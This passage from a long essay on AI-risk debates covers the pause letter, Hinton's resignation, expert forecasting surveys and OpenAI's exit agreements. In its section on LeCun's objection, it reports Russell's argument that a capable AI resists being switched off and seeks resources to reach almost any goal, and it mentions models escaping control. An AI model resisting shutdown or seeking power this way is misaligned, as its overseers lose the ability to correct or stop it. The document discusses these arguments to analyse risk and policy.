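The samples were small, with only ten people in the confederate condition, but the general finding has held up. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. Those studies mostly concern helping a stranger in trouble. Later work found that the effect depends on who the bystanders are and tends to shrink when the emergency is plainly dangerous. This limits how far the smoke experiment applies to AI, since Yudkowsky's engineer would be deciding whether to report a danger to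 herself and everyone else.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts and shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, wrote the most detailed reply to the essay (Grace 2021). She quoted the interviews that Latané and Darley held afterwards, in which the people who had stayed put said they had not believed there was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They also denied paying much attention to the others in the room. Perhaps they were hiding their embarrassment, but they may well have been sincere. If so, Yudkowsky's advice to notice your fear of looking foolish will not help many of the people he wants to reach, because they feel no such fear.

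She also doubted that alarms work as he described. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and people with unconcerned companions still stayed seated. She suspected that people who do leave often do so because a college or an employer requires it, or because the noise is unbearable. In her experience, a group facing real smoke decides what to do by talking. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, a third goes to look, and concern grows or fades depending on what they find.

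On this view, a society can respond to a danger without a moment of general agreement. Countries began to ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which followed years of worry among a few scientists. The molecular biologists' meeting at Asilomar came about in a similar way. Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment slows this process, and she wanted people to correct for it. But she thought the absence of an alarm did not justify acting at once, and she raised the possibility that the groups were sensible and the lone individuals jumpy.

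The analogy also fails in ways that neither of them stressed. Everyone in the room saw the same smoke, but staff at AI companies see systems that the public does not. Leaving a room is easy and obviously the right response to a fire, whereas people who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to pause it or race to build a safe version. Staff at AI companies also earn their living from building AI, while the people in the experiment did not depend on staying in the room for their income.

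Grace's best point may be that people build fire alarms, and decide in advance how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should do when they go off. She thought a statement of concern from Hawking was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgment and others could cite him. Insiders who sign open letters are trying to do the same for their colleagues.

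### Why acting later may be harder

Even if people agree in time, they may no longer be able to change much. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, people can redirect it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from unsurfaced roads. By the time the deaths and pollution became clear, people had built suburbs that nobody could live in without a car.

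Wiener had worried about an operator who notices the danger too late to brake. Collingridge's operator notices in time but cannot afford to stop.

Investment is the first thing that entrenches AI. The 2015 letter describes a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums, so companies put more money into research, which brings further improvements. The signers welcomed this cycle, but a company that has borrowed to build data centres must keep selling the data centres' output, and its shareholders, suppliers and lenders lose money if a government tells it to wait.

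Customers also become dependent. A firm that hands its accounts or programming to an AI system will reorganize around it, and after a few years may no longer employ anyone who can do the work without it. Switching the system off would then cost far more than never having adopted it, so the firm's managers will oppose rules they might have accepted earlier.

Rivalry between states, as well as between companies, adds to both. A government that restrains its own companies may fear that another country will pull ahead. Hawking and his co-authors were already writing of "an IT arms race" in 2014. As AI becomes more useful to armies, each side risks more by trusting the other, and an agreement that would have been easy between two university laboratories becomes a matter of arms control.

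Collingridge's argument also supports a case for patience. If early regulators know too little, they may regulate the wrong problem. Legislators who wrote rules for advanced AI in 2014 could easily have aimed them at board-game programs and missed chatbots, and bad rules can become entrenched too. Amodei, who was asking for slower progress by 2026, still thought that slowing down in 2023 would have been premature. Entrenched technologies can also be changed. Governments got lead out of petrol after most of the world's cars had come to run on it, though this took decades.

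Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to look hard for early signs of error. For AI, this favours measures that keep options open, such as inspection, reporting duties and the pacing tools Song described, over a permanent commitment in either direction.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what delay might cost. The numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast.

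Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year until it comes, and that a government needs six years to pass a law, train inspectors and get a monitoring system working. The chance that AGI does not arrive within six years is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, so a government that starts now has a 26.5% chance of being too late. If it waits five years to start, it needs eleven years in total. The chance that AGI does not arrive in that time is 0.95¹¹, or 56.9%, so the chance of being too late rises by 16.6 percentage points to 43.1%.

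The average wait for AGI in this example is twenty years, so officials could honestly say throughout that they expected it in about two decades. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Real forecasters, unlike the die roller, can learn from events, but the comparison shows that there can be a serious risk of acting too late even when the average date is distant.

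Whether to start now also depends on what is at stake and what starting costs. A common rule is to act if the probability of the harm times the loss that acting would avert is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and starting five years early costs 1 unit. Suppose also that AGI leads to catastrophe in 10% of the cases where it arrives before the government is ready, and that a finished monitoring system would prevent half of these catastrophes. The benefit of starting now is then 0.166 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000, or about 8.3 units. This is well above the cost, so the government should start.

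A sceptic can accept every step and reach the opposite conclusion. With a 0.1% yearly chance of arrival, close to Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years, a five-year delay adds only about 0.5 percentage points. If she also thinks AGI would cause catastrophe in 1% of those cases and early rules would prevent a tenth of them, the benefit falls to 0.005 units. The government should then wait, because by acting early it would lose 200 times what it gains.

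Ng's other claim, that early work is unproductive, changes the result even with the original 5%. Suppose the government would learn enough from five years of progress to finish the job in two more. A late start would then take seven years in all and fail in 30.2% of cases, so waiting would add less than 4 percentage points. If the later job took only one year, waiting would not add any risk. The case for acting early therefore requires that lead times not shrink much, which is fairly plausible for laws and treaties because they depend more on negotiation than on knowledge.

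The rule can also be abused, because anyone who claims a large enough loss can justify almost any expense on a tiny probability. This is why Etzioni compared some warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of heaven is worth a lifetime of devotion. The objection is weak when the risk is 10% but strong when it is one in a billion. Much of the dispute is therefore about the probabilities, and AI Impacts has tried to collect estimates from people who publish in the field.

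### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts ran large surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15% to 21% responded. It asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts put the probability at 50%.

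| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about one. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. A forecast that moves this much after one product cannot have rested on a firm model of progress, much as Yudkowsky suspected. The shift also supports Grace, because many researchers changed their minds in response to ordinary evidence, without an alarm.

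The gap between the columns is harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, but respondents put the two dates 69 years apart in 2023 and 77 years apart in 2016. Yudkowsky thought they were giving numbers they had no way to estimate, under social pressure to sound sober. Two commenters on his essay attributed the gap to the order of the questions. The survey first asked the group considering occupations about several particular jobs, and then which occupation would be among the last to go. People who had already given a late date for that job had to give a later one for all jobs together. Respondents also tended to give later dates when the survey named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

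These differences affect the decision in the worked example. Spread evenly over time, the 2023 forecast for every task gives a yearly chance of about 2.8%, and starting a six-year response five years later raises the risk of being late by 11 percentage points. The forecast for every occupation gives about 0.7% a year, and the same delay raises the risk by 3.5 points. Changing the wording from tasks to occupations therefore cuts the estimated increase in risk by more than two thirds.

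Answers about the worst outcomes have been steadier. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A typical respondent was thus fairly optimistic but still thought the risk far higher than people accept from most technologies. The respondents know how to build AI systems, but that does not make them skilled at forecasting what societies will do with them.

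The wording of the question also affected the answers. In both 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. The median was 10% among respondents asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, although this is one way for the first outcome to happen and so cannot be more likely. The 10% that Scher cited matches the second question, which covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

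## 2023: the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The company had trained both mainly to predict the next word in a vast body of text, but each could draft a contract, explain a joke and write working code, while most earlier AI systems did one kind of task. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored near the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored near the bottom tenth.

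Some researchers began to expect human-level AI much sooner. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), ChatGPT's release significantly influenced how surveyed experts saw progress. The release is also the obvious explanation for the 13-year shift in AI Impacts' forecast between 2022 and 2023. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in August 2023 he wrote that he now expected it within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

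Meanwhile, the companies sped up. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing "a race starts today" when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Google responded with a "Code Red" and a fast-track review for new releases.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. General AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing models.

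The letter asked labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors. The rules had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm caused by AI. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and the letter said that point was "now".

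The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vague. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that total training computation is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover training runs above some limit. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known whether its next model would exceed it. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so any fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

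Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter contained no method for verifying the pause. Inspectors would have needed access to data centres in several countries, and the six-month pause would probably have ended before governments could hire them.

The length of the pause caused another difficulty. The institute told people who feared that China would catch up that six months was too short for that, but it also conceded that the governance it wanted would take longer. A longer pause would have given regulators more time, but it would have made the worry about foreign competitors much harder to dismiss.

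Bengio and Russell advised the institute's staff on the text, and most other signers saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The other signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

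Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly appeared near the top of the letter's list of signatories, apparently calling on his own company to stop. When Gorrell, who writes for the technology publication Pirate Wires, asked the institute about this, its vice president replied that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Altman's name reappeared after the letter spread on Twitter. Pranksters also added Xi Jinping, LeCun and the rapper Ja Rule. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter before its planned release, and it stopped displaying new names until staff could check them. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they were shocked by names on the list and could not trust it.

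The total number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page lists 31,810, probably because many names never passed the checks.

Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, emailed 143 early signers to find out what the genuine ones believed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had expected a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected the labs to stop.

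A paper based on a small sample of the pause letter's signatories found that they signed mainly to get attention from regulators and the public. Some also wanted to give cautious people inside the companies an excuse to slow down. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had once worked at OpenAI, said many people take the pragmatic view that regulation has to wait for a first catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science in South Africa, thought this dangerous because with AI there might be only one chance to get something right. The paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed. Still, it suggests that people who signed the letter did not necessarily agree with all of it, and journalists who wrote that thousands of experts wanted AI stopped were mostly guessing.

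No laboratory paused in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, nevertheless called the letter a success because it had made concern about AI respectable. It probably did succeed by that measure, but almost any open letter with so much press coverage would.

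### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he still worked for Google and did not want to criticize it or other companies in public until he had left. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times article *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, by Metz, reported that he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks. Hinton and two students had built the 2012 system on which much of the later boom depended, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun.

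Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Two days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton gave technical reasons in interviews that week. For decades he had assumed that the brain was ahead of neural networks and that making them more like it would improve them. Large language models made him doubt this. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and the largest models had perhaps a trillion, but GPT-4 stored far more facts than any one person knows, so its learning method might be better. Digital models can also share what they learn faster than people, who have to teach each other in words. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on different material, they can pool the changes to their connections so that every copy has what all of them learned.

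The ability to copy knowledge is an advantage. The comparison of connections is weaker, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. Knowing many facts is also different from being able to plan. Hinton's record of predicting dates is mixed too. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2023.

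When asked how he could work on something so dangerous, Hinton used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that he had stopped saying this. He told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. He was probably right, since other groups were also working on neural networks, but everyone in a race can use that excuse, including the companies he was warning about.

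Hinton was 75 and had no competing product to promote, though he gave up fairly little by leaving Google, since he was near the end of a part-time job. He denied that he had left to attack the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. Three years later he was briefing members of Congress.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of the three companies best placed to build such AI: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Russell, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and notes that Meta's leaders were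 absent. Altman and Gates, whose signatures had been faked in March, both signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, perhaps because of the trouble with the earlier letter.

Altman could not easily have signed the pause letter, which would have committed him to stop work on a successor to GPT-4 while his competitors decided whether to follow. The one-sentence extinction statement contained no demands specific to OpenAI. It also left out how or when extinction might happen and what anyone should do about it, so researchers who feared an engineered virus could sign alongside those who feared a machine takeover, as could people who wanted a ban and people who were hurrying to build the technology first.

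The extinction statement's brevity attracted the executives, but it also makes their signatures harder to interpret. They may have been frightened, or they may have seen an easy way to look responsible. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that it "paints their tech as way more powerful and effective than it is".

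Marketing does not explain why Hinton, who had just given up his job, or the professors of climate science and nuclear policy signed the statement, though it might explain why an executive would. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The statement was a single sentence that gave no reasons, so it could do little more than show people who was worried.

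### LeCun's objection

LeCun, who was still at Meta, replied on Twitter the same day. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought discussing how to make it safe was premature until someone had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog, let alone a person. He later told the BBC that this was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

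LeCun expected engineers to be able to make advanced AI safe when they came to build it. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as social animals, while a machine has only the goals its designers give it. He proposed building systems that predict the results of their possible actions and choose a plan that completes the task within fixed constraints they could not alter. Engineers would test and correct these constraints in weak systems, then gradually build stronger ones. He argued that engineers had made aircraft safe in this way, and that companies have a commercial reason to do the same with AI because few people will buy a product that harms them.

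Russell had answered the argument about domination in a public debate with LeCun in 2019. A robot told to fetch coffee does not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. More generally, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable planner may seek them without wanting power for its own sake. LeCun replied that designers could add other objectives that outweigh this one. They could, but they would have to write "do not harm people" in a form that a machine applies correctly in situations they have not foreseen, which is the difficulty Wiener described in 1960.

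Companies also may not sell the safe systems that engineers can design. LeCun thought large language models were a dead end, but the leading labs were building them. Even if his design would be safe, it would not protect people from a different one that reached the market first. The pause letter objected to this competition, so someone could accept everything LeCun said about the possibility of safe AI and still sign it.

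LeCun's best point is the turbojet comparison, which resembles Ng's point about Mars. Engineers usually learn more from a prototype than from speculation. But a failed turbojet destroys one aircraft and leaves wreckage to study, and LeCun's method works only if AI failures are also small and visible at each stage. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a fairly good example of such a failure, but it also weakens his claim that there was nothing yet to discuss.

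### Extinction and present harms

The pause letter opened by citing extensive research on the risks of AI, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models. Bender, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, objected to this use of it in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said that hypothetical risks drew attention from harm that companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data without permission, producing a flood of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

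They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", arguing that calling a program a mind shifts responsibility from the company that built it to the program. They wanted laws to make companies document their training data and answer for what their products produce, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

Their claim that the letter dealt with none of the current harms is a little unfair, since it called for liability and watermarks, and they supported watermarks themselves. But it offered nothing to the people who filter violent material for AI companies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the long-term concerns were valid but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present dangers.

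The Future of Life Institute answered that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talking about AI doomsday, argued that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That argument does not answer the objection, because a danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from other problems, and whether it does so is a factual question.

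Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two political scientists ran three survey experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance, which stopped them from choosing hypotheses after seeing the results.

| Study | Fielded in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
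| 3 | June | 4,800 in the US |

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

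The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, though they should have fallen if the headlines were distracting people from those harms. The rise in the third study was smaller and could have been due to chance after correction for the number of tests. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

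In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The correction was reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to pass an uncorrected test by chance. They tested for the same drop in the larger third study and found a slight rise that could easily have been due to chance. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading, though a small effect remains possible.

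The experiment is good evidence that reading five headlines about extinction does not generally make an individual reader stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the few minutes before the questions. Participants came from an online panel, and by 2024 most of them had probably already seen a year of such coverage, so the control group had some exposure to it too. A survey also lets people rate every danger as serious, because rating one highly doesn't require them to rate another lower.

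Editors do not have this freedom. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story, and measuring readers' concern cannot show which story was dropped. Legislators are even more constrained, because a committee can hold only so many hearings in a session and a minister can take only a few bills through parliament. They also hear from lobbyists, whom no headline experiment includes. Testing the objection in newsrooms and legislatures would require counting articles, hearings and budgets before and after the warnings, and separating the warnings' effect from that of ChatGPT itself. The stronger form of what Gebru and her colleagues feared therefore remains an open question.

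### What governments did

The best-documented response to the pause letter came from European legislators. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, published their own letter. They found parts of the institute's text alarmist but agreed with its central message, promised rules for very powerful AI, and called for a global summit. Europe would have had an AI law without the pause letter. The European Commission had proposed the act two years earlier, and governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out. Negotiators agreed on the law's final form in December, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The pause letter may have strengthened those duties.

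The institute also claimed some influence on UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Within days of the letter, UNESCO called on governments to apply its ethical principles for AI. Those principles dated from 2021, so the letter affected at most the timing of the call.

Before the extinction statement, US Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that the government should license the most capable models. In July seven companies made voluntary promises that included outside testing before release. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share safety test results. These requirements resemble the pause letter's request for oversight of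 large-scale computing. But researchers had proposed such thresholds for other reasons too, and the order also covered many other subjects, from civil rights to immigration.

The extinction statement's effect on British policy is hard to separate from other influences. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and their joint statement already mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement appeared six days later. Sunak told the public that the government was looking at it very carefully, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The order of events suggests that the extinction statement helped, but Sunak had already met the executives, and he also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit. Without drafts of the decision or the recollections of the officials who worked on it, nobody can say whether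 the summit would have happened anyway.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and attributed some of the danger to problems of controlling AI and aligning it with human intent. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, although they agreed on little else about technology.

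The declaration is not binding and does not mention extinction or a pause. Its references to bias, privacy and fairness are some evidence against the distraction objection, although governments can easily list concerns without acting on them. More than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers complained in an open letter that the organizers had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and given too much weight to speculative risks and large companies.

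On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament in her annual address. She used it to argue for an international panel of scientists to advise governments on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. At Bletchley the British government announced a smaller step of that kind, a report on the state of the science, and asked Bengio to lead it.

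## 2024: resignations, silence agreements and the right to warn

Two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to put the mission of building AGI that benefits everyone ahead of investors. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed the revolt partly to employees' equity, which could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary startup.

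The directors never said they had acted because of a danger from AI. But employees who worried about safety had counted on the board to restrain the executives, and it had just tried and failed to remove one. Several of these employees left over the next six months.

### Four departures

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then publicly regretted it. When he resigned on 14 May 2024, he gave no safety reason and no warning, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, a name that leaves room for speculation about his motives.

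Jan Leike resigned the same day. He and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities until they reached a breaking point. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team. Within two weeks Leike joined Anthropic, which also develops advanced AI, so he evidently objected to how OpenAI built it rather than to building it at all.

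William Saunders, an engineer on the same team, had left in February. He later compared OpenAI to the builders of the Titanic. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's internal controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator could check that claim against access records.

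Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in April. He had joined in 2022 hoping that the company would put more effort into safety as its models improved. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then investigated further and confirmed that a small test had used the model. The incident was minor, but the public probably would not have heard of it from either company.

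### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests in stages as people work. Silicon Valley employees generally think of vested equity like wages already in the bank.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported the terms of the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all of their vested equity. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed counted as a breach. The software developer Willison copied the article's main passage to his blog.

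A promise not to disparage a company covers true statements, and defamation law already gives companies a remedy against false ones. Secrecy made the promise more effective, because outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI could easily have concluded that there was little to criticize, and someone weighing a job offer could not find out what leaving might cost. In two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven days, which left departing staff little time to get advice. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so former employees who kept them could sell them only when the company arranged a sale.

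Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that made up most of his family's wealth. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put its value at nearly $2 million.

The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the apology, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, although the provision concerned most of what his employees earned.

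Within a week OpenAI was emailing former employees to release them from their non-disparagement agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. *Bloomberg* confirmed the change, but *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether everyone had received the email, since anyone still bound by the old terms could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adapted a method from internet companies, which post a notice that they have never received a secret demand for customer data and delete it if they receive one. If former employees who were free to speak said so publicly, readers could infer that the others might still be bound. Few former employees had done this by then.

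In July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement promises. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. There was no sign that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity, the most coercive part of OpenAI's arrangement.

The same month, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking even to federal regulators, which could be illegal. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to Altman about the agreements, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the senator's office.

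### The letter of 4 June

Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that thirteen people signed the open letter on the right to warn, eleven of them current or former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name, which suggests that the signers' fear of retaliation was sincere.

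*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains why existing law did not help its signatories. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken a rule, such as an accountant who finds fraud. No rule forbade a company to train a model that its staff thought might escape control, so an employee who reported this could cite no violation. Some American laws protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal one covers only government employees and that most states require a legal violation, though New York does not. They doubt that the law would have clearly protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government.

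The signers asked companies to commit to the letter's four principles, since they could not change the law themselves. The commitment to give up non-disparagement agreements covered only criticism about risk. A company could still have forbidden complaints about pay or management, and it would have had an incentive to classify a safety complaint as one of those.

The signers wanted employees to be able to verify that the reporting channel was anonymous, rather than having to trust their employer's promise not to trace messages. After the events of November 2023, the signers had reason to doubt that a company's own governance could resist its financial incentives, so they also wanted the channel to reach people outside the company.

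The last principle, which protected staff who published confidential information as a last resort, was the most contentious. Staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed. Until then, they would remain free to take their concerns to the public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, and Google declined to comment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety and security committee that included Altman. The hotline partly meets the request for a channel, but its reports go to the company. An employee concerned about Altman's judgment would have had little reason to raise it with a committee he sat on.

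Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the field needed some form of whistleblower protection. But he objected to the letter because he thought it would let safety staff publish confidential material at their own discretion, and that such disclosures could be dangerous.

He had a point, because a description of how a model helped to design a pathogen might help someone else do it, and details of weak security could make the model easier to steal. An employee who sees only part of the evidence may be wrong, and retracting the claim would not make the leaked information secret again. Leaks can also make dangers harder to notice, because a company that cannot trust its staff will tell fewer of them what its tests have found. The letter let employees decide for themselves when other processes had failed, which offers little protection against sincere mistakes.

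Such reasons justify keeping particular facts secret, or sending them to officials with security clearance, but not a lifelong ban on criticism, since someone can say that a company neglects safety without revealing anything about its models. Achiam himself suggested a narrower policy that would protect discussion of risk but not the release of confidential material.

### Employees, employers and SB 1047

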